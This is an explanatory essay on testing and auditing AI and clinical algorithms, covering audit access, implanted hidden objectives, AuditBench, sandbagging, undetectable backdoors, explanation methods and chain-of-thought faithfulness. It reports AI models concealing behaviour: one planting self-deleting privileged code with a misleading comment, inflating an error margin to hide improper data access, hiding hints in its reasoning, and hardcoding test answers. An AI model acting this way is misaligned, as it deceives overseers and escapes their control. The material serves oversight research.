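Some tests come close to matching real use. OpenAI has tested models on users' past conversations with identifying details removed, and the models could barely tell these from real use. Igor Ivanov, who designed a set of alignment tests called LURE, says that models could not distinguish them from data from real use. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* recommends realistic tests, along with limiting what models learn about evaluation during training and suppressing their awareness of being tested. However, if developers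 train models on realistic tests, later models may learn to recognise them. The most dangerous situations are also the hardest to imitate, because testers cannot give a model a real chance to attack a power grid.

Another remedy is to train a model to behave the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Cheema calls this evaluation invariance, and Anthropic asks for it in the written principles it trains Claude on. Testers can check for it by running the same task with and without a cue about whether it is a test, as peralice did. A small difference in behaviour is reassuring only if the cue changes what the model believes. If the model suspects a test in both versions, the comparison will show no difference, however much that suspicion affects its behaviour.

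### Watching the system and limiting its use

The road tests that exposed Volkswagen are a reason to keep measuring a system after release. A company can also expand a system's use in stages, using the same 3/n rule. After 10,000 sessions without a serious failure, it could allow another 20,000 sessions of the same kind and expect no more than about six serious failures. This works well for failures that people notice quickly and can fix, but not for a failure that would be catastrophic the first time.

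Monitoring also becomes harder once a hospital's nurses act on the alarm's pages, because some of the patients they reach in time will never need intensive care. Those pages look like false alarms in the records, so the alarm's figures may get worse as it helps more patients. A hospital can avoid this problem by introducing the alarm on randomly chosen wards and comparing how patients do there with how they do on the other wards.

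Monitoring AI systems in use is still a young practice. O'Brien cites a NIST report that found broad agreement on the need for it but few tested methods. Useful evidence sometimes turns up while people are looking for something else. For example, recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations led Anthropic, in its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, to raise its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

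Suppliers and hospitals can also reduce what testing has to show by setting limits on how a system is used. A supplier that has tested its alarm on adult medical wards can approve it only for those wards, and a hospital can agree in advance to switch it off if the share of patients who set off an alert doubles. That rule would have stopped the sepsis model in the first weeks of the pandemic. Such limits are harder to write for a chatbot that people use for almost anything, but a company can still restrict which accounts, files and machines the chatbot can reach.

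A backup makes a weaker test result acceptable. If a second system catches 99 out of 100 failures of an aircraft's software, the software can fail as often as once in 10 million hours instead of once in a billion. Engineers could then confirm its reliability by running a thousand copies for about three and a half years without a failure. But the calculation holds only if the backup still works when the main software fails. Failures of both at once are too rare to measure by testing, so engineers have to examine the two designs to judge whether they share a weakness.

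## Does looking inside find faults that testing misses?

Engineers can check two aircraft programs for a shared weakness because people wrote both programs and other people can read them. A neural network is stored as a file of numbers, and an auditor who inspects it may learn nothing that she wouldn't have learned from another month of testing. Researchers have started to measure how much auditors learn from looking inside by hiding a known fault in a model, giving auditors different kinds of access, and counting how often the auditors find it.

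### The dispute over auditors' access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors who can only enter inputs and read outputs miss too much. A system accepts far more inputs than auditors can try, so their tests can miss faults that appear only on unusual inputs. Auditors also can't examine the system's parts separately. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter added on top, which matters if someone later runs the model without the filter. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

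Auditors who have a model's weights can search for failures as an attacker would, study the activations, and train the model a little further to see whether it has dangerous abilities that it doesn't normally show. Auditors who have documents and data can trace a problem to a decision the developers made. Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better methods than access to source code, such as checking inputs against outputs, but Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

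Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call black-box access the minimum that every auditor should have, and stress the quality of the evidence it provides. If an auditor learns that few of the patients in the ward alarm's training records were women, she has reason to worry but no proof that the alarm treats women worse. If she enters pairs of records that differ only in the patient's sex and the women get lower scores, the supplier can't deny that the alarm caused the difference. The same test works on any design, is easy to repeat after an update, and can cover situations that haven't happened yet.

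The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that some audits need more than black-box tests, which can't establish what developers intended or whether they followed good practice. Casper and colleagues focus mostly on finding faults, and Cen and Alur on proving them. An auditor has to do both, and can use the weights or documents to decide what to test and the outputs to confirm a fault. They disagree mainly about how much access auditors should ask for by default. Cen and Alur think auditors often don't need access to the whole development process, because nobody can tailor a large programme of audits to every system. Casper and colleagues want more access wherever the stakes call for more scrutiny, and want every audit report to state what access the auditors had.

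Cen and Alur would decide how much access an auditor gets by treating the audit as a statistical test, which starts from a presumption, as a trial does. If the law presumes that the alarm is fair, the auditor has to prove otherwise and needs enough access to do so. If the law presumes that it is unfair, the supplier has to produce evidence that it is fair, and so has a reason to open its files. This is a sensible way to frame the question, but the answer then depends mostly on which presumption the regulator picks.

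### A health algorithm that predicted costs

In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed how much data and design documents can add to testing. They studied software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. The software gave every patient a risk score and automatically put forward those above the 97th percentile. It did not use race as an input, so an auditor who entered pairs of records differing only in race would have found no difference in their scores.

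Obermeyer's team had the scores and health records of 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at a large hospital. At the 97th percentile of scores, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8, so black patients had to be sicker to get the same score.

The explanation was that the developers had trained the software to predict medical costs, as a stand-in for medical need. But black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they had less access to care. Even software that predicted costs perfectly would therefore have underrated their needs. The team confirmed this by training new models on the same data with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the target was cost, and 26.7 per cent when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

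The researchers found the disparity in the patients' records and traced it to the choice of target, which also suggested a repair. They didn't have to interpret any weights. This strongly supports outside-the-box access. It also shows a limit of querying a system with invented patients, who have no real illnesses to compare with their scores.

### The auditing game

Obermeyer's team could find the fault because it showed in ordinary records. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested a harder case in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They used a "model organism", a model trained to have a known fault so that researchers can score methods for finding it.

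Researchers began by inventing an academic paper that described 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's replies during training. According to this paper, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The researchers trained a chatbot on documents about the invented findings, then trained it to act on 47 of the biases while hiding that it was doing so. The chatbot's many odd habits all served one aim, which was to get high scores from a flawed reward model.

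Four teams who didn't know any of this then investigated the chatbot. The three teams that had the weights and the training data all found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send prompts, and failed. That fits what Casper and colleagues would predict, but one failed team is very little evidence, and the other three had two advantages over it. The training data probably mattered more than the weights, because anyone who searched the data for the right words would find the invented paper.

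Anthropic later had AI agents play the same game, since a person who knows the answer can't play twice. A single agent won 13 per cent of the time. When many agents worked in parallel and another process pooled their findings, the win rate rose to 42 per cent. Single agents did worse mainly because they tended to fix on an early guess. Interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were both important to winning.

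The main interpretability tool in these games was the sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a model's activations into thousands of "features", only a few of which are active at once. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it, so one might be labelled "chocolate in recipes". Agents could win with a sparse autoencoder built from the chatbot's own training data, but not with one built from data that left out the invented documents. The tool may therefore have been largely an indirect way of searching the training data.

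### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Testing tools on one faulty chatbot can't show which tools work in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 faulty chatbots for *AuditBench* from an open-weight model with 70 billion weights. They gave each of 14 behaviours to four models. The behaviours included flattering every user, quietly favouring Russia's interests, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The researchers implanted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to admit it. They needed this second stage because models that had learned from documents initially confessed in response to about 51 per cent of test prompts. The stronger method reduced that to about 2 per cent.

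An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. Every set let the agent hold ordinary conversations with the model, and 12 also included other tools. After each investigation, the agent submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. This standard is more lenient than the one for a human auditor who had to commit to one conclusion.

| What the agent had besides conversation | Share of investigations it won |
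|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| A version of the model with its activations shifted towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Replies whose opening words a helper model had chosen | 51.6% |
| Messages that the model wrote in the role of the user | 53.2% |
| Raw text that a helper model started and the model continued | 58.0% |

The three best tools are all black-box. In each, a helper model writes many varied prompts and returns all the results at once. The tools work by taking the model out of its usual role, since a chatbot that doesn't reveal a fault when answering as the assistant may still reveal it when writing the user's side of the conversation. This requires more access than a chat window gives. A company can easily withhold that access from its customers, so an auditor might have to request it specially.

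White-box tools did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but lowered it by between three and four percentage points on models with the stronger training. They did help in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a user brought up specific legislation. Conversation alone exposed this in one investigation out of 16. The agent succeeded in eight with a sparse autoencoder, whose active features included several about AI governance, and in 14 with an "activation oracle", a model trained to describe another model's activations. But two of the black-box tools reached 15, so looking inside was unnecessary even here. No white-box tool helped with the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers. Having that model write users' messages exposed the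 behaviour in 14 or 15 investigations out of 16, because it kept inventing users who worked at Anthropic.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) took another approach to the same models, comparing each one with the original it came from. A white-box method that isolates the main change in the weights did much better than earlier tools on models trained on documents, but hardly helped on those trained on conversations. A method that compares only the two models' next-word probabilities did equally well.

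The success rates also depend on how the researchers put the fault in. Having the models continue raw text exposed more than 80 per cent of the behaviours they had learned from documents, as might be expected, because such models readily write similar documents. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which kind of model organism most resembles a model whose fault arose by accident.

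AuditBench also favours black-box tools, because the researchers had checked that every behaviour showed up in the models' replies. Looking inside should help more when a model's replies don't reveal the behaviour. In a 2025 game about "sandbagging", where a model deliberately hides its abilities, Jordan Taylor and colleagues found that black-box methods failed because the models imitated a weaker model well. Further training on a single correct answer restored the models' full performance, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so an auditor who relied on it would have wrongly accused some of them.

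### From evidence to conclusion

Some AuditBench tools produced clear evidence of the hidden behaviour but didn't help the agent find it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

Agents often underuse good tools. In two thirds of the investigations where they could have the model continue raw text, they never tried it. This is why the helper model made such a difference. Without it, the same prompting methods did no better than conversation.

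Other tools mislead agents. When the researchers shifted a model's activations towards honesty, the model often confessed to faults it didn't have, and the agent then spent its time on those.

The hardest step is getting from a clue to the right hypothesis. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that simply returned the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming. Their connection to the cheating is easy to see once the answer is known, but the agents responded by asking general questions about puzzles and code. Agents also misinterpreted black-box evidence. In the Petri transcripts, another model became more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and agents mistook this for flattery.

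Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, found a similar gap when they tested Anthropic's own procedure. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts for each model, and a human auditor had two hours to judge all five. He identified every one correctly using only their behaviour. The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The agent had almost always flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but averaging over thousands of them hid the evidence. The auditor found it by reading the worst-scoring transcripts.

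Testing therefore worked well on models that did not try to hide their faults. A new tool may also help little until someone learns to use it, so AuditBench's figures for white-box tools partly measure the skill of the agent using them, Claude Haiku 4.5. More capable agents may learn more from the same readings.

### Turning activations into sentences

A tool that produced plain sentences might leave less room for misreading. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, described a way to train one. It works as follows:

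1. Researchers run the model they want to study on some text and copy its activations at one word and one layer. This gives a long list of numbers.
2. A copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives the list in place of a word in a fixed prompt, and writes a short description of it.
3. Another copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to produce the original list.
4. The training program measures how far apart the two lists are and adjusts both copies to bring them closer.

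If h is the original list, ĥ the rebuilt one and h̄ the average of all the lists, the measure of success is

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

A score of 0 means the descriptions are no more useful than always guessing the average, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

A description could score well without being true or even readable, because the two copies could have developed a private code. To prevent that, the researchers first trained them on ordinary summaries written by another model. Afterwards, they checked whether rewording the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstruction worse. It barely did, so most of the information seems to be in the plain meaning of the words.

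The descriptions contain some false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. General themes are more reliable than details, and a claim that recurs at several neighbouring words is more likely to be true. Researchers can check claims about the text by rereading it, but not claims about the model's internal state. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) therefore treats the descriptions as leads to confirm by other methods.

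One such lead came when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and before anything in the question clearly suggested it. So the researchers suspected faulty training examples, and they found some that paired a question translated into English with an answer still in the original language.

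Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the chatbot from the auditing game. This time the AI agents could not search the training data, and the researchers had not used the invented documents to build the verbaliser. Agents given the verbaliser's descriptions found the hidden objective in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts. Agents without them succeeded in less than 3 per cent, even with other interpretability tools. Typically, a successful agent got the chatbot to add chocolate to a recipe and then read a description of this as a known bias of reward models.

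This is the clearest scored result so far in favour of looking inside, because the tool revealed something that conversation almost never did, without access to the training data. But agents given the descriptions still failed about six times in seven. The result also depended on the layer. Descriptions from a later layer mentioned individual biases but not their common cause, and an auditor who doesn't know what she is looking for won't know which layer to read. When agents could search only the early training data, which contained the invented documents, searching worked well and the descriptions added nothing.

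The method also takes too much compute to use for monitoring a whole training run, because the verbaliser generates about 500 tokens for each word it describes.

### What internal readings added at Anthropic

Model organisms are useful because someone knows which fault was planted, but Anthropic has also used these tools on models with no planted fault. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected organisations in April, describes how Anthropic searched training records. Anthropic chose sparse-autoencoder features linked to ideas such as deception and unsafe behaviour, and flagged any record in which one of them was unusually active. Another Claude model grouped the flagged records, and people read the worst ones.

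In one record from the company's internal use, an early version of the model needed to edit files it had no permission to change. In a settings file, it planted code that would run with greater privileges and then delete itself. A comment in the code gave a reason for the deletion that a reviewer might have believed, which was to keep later file comparisons tidy. But features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active while the model was writing, and the verbaliser described the step as a "cleanup to avoid detection". The internal readings pointed to concealment as the motive, which the comment had hidden behind a harmless explanation.

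In another record, the model was told not to look at database entries that contained the answer to its task, but its search was too broad and returned the answer anyway. This was probably an accident, because no suspicious features were active when the model wrote the search. They became active once the answer appeared. The model then submitted the answer and widened its stated margin of error to look less suspicious. It stated this motive in its written reasoning, so a careful reader could have caught the cover-up without special tools.

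Seeing that a feature is active doesn't show what effect it has. When researchers suppressed a feature for unsafe and risky code, the model stopped hunting for passwords and tried ordinary methods. Strengthening the feature also stopped the search, because the model then refused the task as unsafe. Some kinds of misbehaviour had become more common during the later stages of training, and the researchers had little success tracing this to particular features. In some cases, a plain text search of the training data explained the increase.

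Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 again reports internal signs that the model represented its reckless actions as transgressions while it carried them out. These findings help researchers decide which records to read and how to interpret them. They can't show how many faults the tools missed, since nobody knows how many there were. Anthropic was also examining its own models.

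### When the test models are badly made

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, applied this kind of experiment to medicine. They trained versions of a small language model, each with one of three biases in answering medical questions: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis if the patient was a woman, choosing aggressive treatment if the patient was young, or choosing a low dose if the patient was Asian. An AI auditor then investigated 163 versions in which the training had worked. It saw ten biased answers, could ask further questions, and was scored from 1 to 5 on how well it described the bias.

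The auditor did best on race, less well on sex and worst on age. All three white-box tools helped with race. With age, shifting the model's activations towards honesty lowered the average score by 0.21. Much of the difference came from whether a version mentioned the patient's race, sex or age in its reasoning. When it did, the auditor usually found the bias without looking inside the model (the correlation was 0.79).

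Wang and colleagues also warn that poorly made model organisms can distort these comparisons. Researchers usually check that the fault is present but not whether the training damaged the model in other ways. One published set of models had learned to answer questions about buying cars with a single "yes" or "no". These models give no reasons when an auditor asks for them, which makes questioning look less effective than it is. Damage can also make white-box tools look worse. In a second published set, the better a model had kept its general knowledge, the more its hidden quirk showed up in the "logit lens", a tool that shows which words a model's middle layers make most likely. Narrow training also sometimes leaves an obvious trace in the activations, which makes white-box tools look better than they would on a natural fault.

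They recommend training models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, then averaging the trained model with the original. In one version with the age bias, moving a fifth of the way back to the original preserved the bias almost completely. However, all their evidence linking damage to audit results is correlational, and the direction of the correlation varied. Audits revealed less in versions with the sex bias when those versions had kept more of the original model's conversational ability.

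The warning applies to AuditBench. Wang and colleagues list it among the projects that measured only whether the fault was present, although its current version also reports checks for lost ability to follow instructions. The warning is a good reason not to read much into a difference of a few percentage points between tools, but it matters less for the largest differences, such as 1 success in 16 against 15 in 16.

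### Faults that nobody can find

People eventually found all of these faults. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir, 2022) proved that some faults can escape every practical search. A backdoor lets its maker get any output they want from a model by secretly changing the input.

The result covers any model when auditors have only black-box access. A dishonest supplier could add a step to the ward alarm that checks whether the last decimal places of the readings form a valid digital signature, the kind of code that banks use to authenticate messages. If they do, the alarm gives the score the supplier has chosen. Nobody can produce a valid signature without the supplier's secret key, so an auditor could test the alarm on any practical number of patients without triggering the backdoor. An auditor who can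 inspect the software could find the extra step.

Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed backdoors that stay hidden from an auditor who has all the weights and the training data, but they proved this only for two simple kinds of model. One uses "random Fourier features", in which a formula with random numbers transforms the inputs before the model learns anything. The other is a network with a single hidden layer, whose weights are also random. A dishonest supplier creates the backdoor by drawing these random numbers in a slightly different way. To detect it, an auditor would have to distinguish the altered numbers from honestly drawn ones. The proofs show that this is infeasible if certain mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer, an assumption similar to those used in encryption.

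The proof doesn't cover the ward alarm, which has two hidden layers and weights that were all set by training, or the large language models that people use today. It also concerns deliberate sabotage, and there is no reason to expect accidental faults to be so well hidden. But it means that no one can promise, in general, that auditors with full access will find every fault. If a model is one of the vulnerable kinds, the hospital could instead prevent the fault by drawing the random numbers in public, as in the visa lottery, and asking the supplier to prove it used them. That protection comes from checking how the model was built, and inspecting the finished model can't provide it.

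### What a clean audit is worth

If auditors can miss faults, a clean report should lower people's suspicion without removing it. By how much depends on how many faults the audit catches. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that one model in ten has a hidden fault, and that an audit catches half of such faults and never raises a false alarm. Among 1,000 models, 100 are faulty. The audit catches 50 of them and passes the other 50 along with the 900 sound ones. The chance that a model with a clean report has a fault is therefore

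(0.10 × 0.5) / (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90) = 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 5.3%

The clean report has roughly halved the risk. A clean report from an audit that catches 90 per cent of faults would reduce it to about 1.1 per cent. If the audit catches only 15 per cent, like the agents that read descriptions of activations, a clean report would leave the risk at about 8.6 per cent, so a buyer would learn little from it.

A second audit that catches half of the remaining faults would bring the 5.3 per cent down to about 2.7. But if it uses the same tools, it will probably miss the same faults and change very little. This risk of repeated misses is a better argument for looking inside than the average scores on AuditBench. A white-box tool that succeeds less often overall can still be worth adding if it catches faults that conversation misses, as happened in the auditing game.

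False alarms matter too. If the audit in the example also flagged a tenth of the sound models, 90 of the 140 models it flagged would be sound. Treutlein's auditor correctly identified the harmless models but still thought they might be saboteurs, because they behaved worse than the company's released models.

The catch rate is the least certain number in the calculation, because researchers can only measure it on faults they planted themselves. Even so, a hospital that receives a clean report on an alarm should ask how many planted faults the same auditors found, and of what kinds. If the auditors have never been tested on planted faults, the hospital can't work out from the report how much risk is left.

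## Are explanations true to the system, and do they help people judge it?

An audit report covers the alarm as a whole, but the nurse decides about one patient at a time. Suppliers therefore often add a post-hoc explanation to each score, like the "main factors" on the nurse's screen. Such an explanation can misdescribe how the score was computed, and even an accurate one may not help nurses make better decisions.

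Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches how the system reached its output. Faithfulness doesn't determine whether an explanation helps people. The alarm's file of weights is completely faithful to the computation but would help nobody, while a made-up explanation could still send the nurse to a patient who needs her.

### How LIME and SHAP share out a score

LIME and SHAP, which date from 2016 and 2017, are probably the best-known methods for producing such explanations. Both need only black-box access, because they work by changing the inputs and recording how the output moves. Suppose everything about a patient stays fixed except two readings, and the alarm gives these scores:

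| Breathing | Blood pressure | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 0.20 |
| Fast | Normal | 0.40 |
| Normal | Low | 0.30 |
| Fast | Low | 0.81 |

The patient has both signs, so her score is 0.61 higher than it would be with normal readings. SHAP divides the 0.61 using a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing a team's winnings among its members. It adds the readings one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the score. If breathing comes first, it raises the score by 0.20 and blood pressure then raises it by 0.41. If blood pressure comes first, it raises the score by 0.10 and breathing then raises it by 0.51. Breathing therefore gets (0.20 + 0.51)/2 = 0.355, and blood pressure gets (0.41 + 0.10)/2 = 0.255.

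LIME makes altered copies of the patient, gets the alarm's score for each, and fits a simple formula to the results. Copies that resemble the patient more closely count for more. If each changed reading halves a copy's influence, the best-fitting formula is

score ≈ 0.06 + 0.41 × (fast breathing) + 0.31 × (low blood pressure)

where each bracket is 1 if the patient has the sign and 0 if she doesn't. For this patient the formula gives 0.78, which is close to the real 0.81.

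The two methods give different values for breathing because they average the same four scores in different ways, and both calculations are correct. Neither method shows the most useful fact in the table, which is that either sign alone raises the score modestly and the two together raise it a lot. Both results are also easy to misread. A nurse who sees that breathing contributed 0.355 might expect the score to fall by that much if the patient's breathing returned to normal, but it would fall by 0.51.

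With 100 readings there are too many combinations to try, so the programs try only a sample. They also have to replace the readings they leave out, often with values from other patients, which can produce combinations no real patient would have.

### When explanations ignored the model

In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested methods that explain image classifiers by highlighting the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, which destroyed what it had learned. A faithful explanation should have changed completely. Some methods' explanations did, but guided backpropagation, a popular method, kept highlighting much the same outlines. Its pictures looked like the output of a program that only finds edges, so people could easily have mistaken them for evidence that the network was looking at the right object.

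Two years later, Dylan Slack and colleagues showed how a dishonest developer could exploit the unrealistic cases that LIME and SHAP create. They built a model that predicted reoffending from race alone, but switched to an irrelevant feature when it detected an unrealistic case. LIME's explanations pointed to the irrelevant feature instead of race. The trick worked less reliably on SHAP, but SHAP's explanations often looked harmless too. An auditor who relied on either method could have approved a racist model.

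LIME and SHAP are still widely used. Long and colleagues describe explanations of single predictions, the kind both methods provide, as the most common for deep neural networks. The criticism has become more mathematical since 2020. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) cites proofs that finding explanations that are both simple and exactly faithful is computationally infeasible for most complex models. It also cites a 2024 proof by Blair Bilodeau and colleagues that methods such as SHAP can do no better than random guessing when people use them to infer how a neural network behaves.

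The misreading of the 0.355 suggests why. SHAP compares the patient with some notion of an ordinary patient, so its figure doesn't necessarily show what would happen if her breathing slowed a little. The direct way to find out is to enter the slower rate and look at the score. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise found that methods designed for one specific question can be much more reliable than general-purpose ones. LIME and SHAP are therefore reasonable for generating suspicions about a model, but are poor evidence that it has no fault.

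### What language models leave out

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It looks like an explanation of the answer because it is in plain sentences and comes from the system itself. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using written reasoning treated it as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI.

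Researchers test whether a model's explanations are true to its reasoning by planting hints. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a remark such as "a Stanford professor believes the answer is C". If the model switches to C, the hint has almost certainly influenced it, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that when Yanda Chen and colleagues did this in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

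Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of them. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was only weakly related to model size. Models most often acknowledged hints that described a stolen answer key (79.4 per cent) and least often acknowledged a claim that they had given the same answer before (35.5 per cent).

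DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8 per cent of the time in Young's experiment, nearly double the earlier figure, but this doesn't show that models have become more honest since 2025. Young thinks the more explicit hints were probably part of the reason, and the rate also depends on how the cases are classified. A second method of classifying the same 10,276 cases put the overall rate at 82.6 per cent instead of 69.7.

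Many users never see the full reasoning. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning traces referred to the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. Young interprets this gap as suppression, though final answers are also shorter and usually omit much of the working. Someone who reads only the answer usually won't learn about the hint.

Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, compared the written reasoning of three small models with their activations. They asked the models questions such as who the mother of Hailey Bieber's spouse is. A model might identify the spouse as Justin Bieber and use that to find his mother, or it might recall the final answer directly and write the intermediate step without using it. To distinguish these cases, the researchers trained probes, which are small programs that read one kind of information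 from the activations. In 32 to 54 per cent of answers, depending on the model, the written reasoning named an intermediate person or thing that the probe couldn't find.

Across three kinds of task, agreement between the probes and the reasoning scored between 0.448 and 0.759, where 1 is perfect. The probes were right in 83 to 91 per cent of test cases, so their errors account for some of the disagreement, but are unlikely to explain all of it.

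### When a model has to write things down

A model can use a hint like "the answer is C" without writing anything about it, but a harder hint may force it to write out some of its working, which people can then read. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested this on eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They gave each model 60 science questions that it could usually answer correctly without help.

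The simple hint was a wrong answer in a block of data beside the question. The harder hint gave a rule for computing an answer, such as the remainder when X + D is divided by 4, where A is 0, B is 1 and so on. X + D is 23 + 3 = 26, which leaves a remainder of 2, so the hinted answer is C.

All eleven models sometimes followed the simple hint without mentioning it. The rate at which they did so was 3 to 38 percentage points above chance, with GPT-5.5 the highest. With the harder hint, the rate fell close to chance for most models and to 5 points above chance for GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 often followed the harder hint too, but almost always showed its working. The experiment doesn't establish whether the other models were unable to use the harder hint silently or were less inclined to use it once they had to reason about it.

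Models also differ in how much they can do without written working. Most of the models needed it to find the remainder when the product of two large numbers is divided by 4, but Opus 4.8 did nearly as well without it. The task is easier than it looks, since only the last two digits of each number affect the remainder. A result for one model therefore doesn't carry over to the next, which may be able to do more without writing out its steps.

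The models usually wrote out their working even when they could have reached the answer without doing so. Dhoot and colleagues suspect that training has made this a habit, in which case different training could remove it. They tested one open model, OLMo-3, at successive stages of its training. After training on example answers, it hid 43 per cent of the hints it followed, and some of its reasoning openly described giving up a correct calculation for the planted answer. After the next stage, which trains on preferred and rejected answers, it followed fewer hints but hid 57 per cent of those it followed, often by constructing an argument for the planted answer. This result comes from one model and one set of questions, but it shows that ordinary training can change how openly a model reasons.

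### Incomplete reasoning as evidence

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) argues that people who monitor models need only enough of the reasoning to detect what worries them. Suppose a model is given a problem with a clue that the answer is 7 + 8 × 2. The model writes that it dreamt it should multiply 8 by 2, adds 7, and answers 23. It has misstated where the idea came from, but anyone who reads the working can see that it didn't solve the problem itself.

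METR gave models mathematics problems that were too hard for them, along with clues to the answers. In 21,272 runs where the model needed written working to use the clue, METR found only three in which it might have hidden both the clue and the working. A second AI, which read the model's reasoning without seeing the clue, detected 99.3 per cent of the runs that used one. It did about as well when the clues were so easy that the model needed no working.

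The detector also wrongly flagged 3.8 per cent of honest runs, which matters if misbehaviour is rare. If one run in 1,000 used a clue, only about one flag in 39 would be correct, and people would still have to read the incorrectly flagged runs. METR had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, which may have made them mention the clues more often.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests don't distinguish false reasoning from incomplete reasoning. A few sentences can't list everything that influenced a computation spread across billions of weights. They applied other tests to reasoning that had failed the hint test in three small models. In one, they trained the model to forget a single written step and checked whether its answer changed. For one model, at least half of the reasoning they could examine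 this way contained a step that affected the answer.

They also had the models answer each question many times. For one model, at least one of 16 attempts mentioned the professor's hint about 90 per cent of the time, and they take the rise with more attempts as a sign that the explanations are incomplete. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because if each attempt had an independent 13 per cent chance of mentioning the hint, 16 attempts would reach about 89 per cent, yet someone who read a single answer would still miss it seven times in eight. More attempts made little difference for hints hidden in data or in visual marks.

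How much the omissions matter depends on what the reader wants to know. A model probably has to write out its reasoning to plan an elaborate sabotage of a company, so monitors have good reason to read that reasoning. It is less useful to a patient who wonders whether her race affected a diagnosis, because a bias like that can influence the answer as simply as the professor's hint did, and the model may never mention it.

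### Trials with doctors

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent trial of explanations among specialists. 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 patients from short descriptions and scans. One group worked alone. The others received advice from the language model GPT-4 in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

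Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis (95 per cent confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). But they also received better advice, because GPT-4 was right about 16 of the 20 patients when it reasoned step by step and 15 when it didn't. The advantage remained after adjustment for this. It was no longer significant when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the patients for whom GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, though that left fewer cases and removed some in which the advice could have made the most difference.

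Spitzer and colleagues' figures don't clearly support their conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helped doctors catch the model's errors. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30.4 per cent of the time with that reasoning and 30.6 per cent with the brief format. With the list, they followed a wrong first suggestion 80 per cent of the time.

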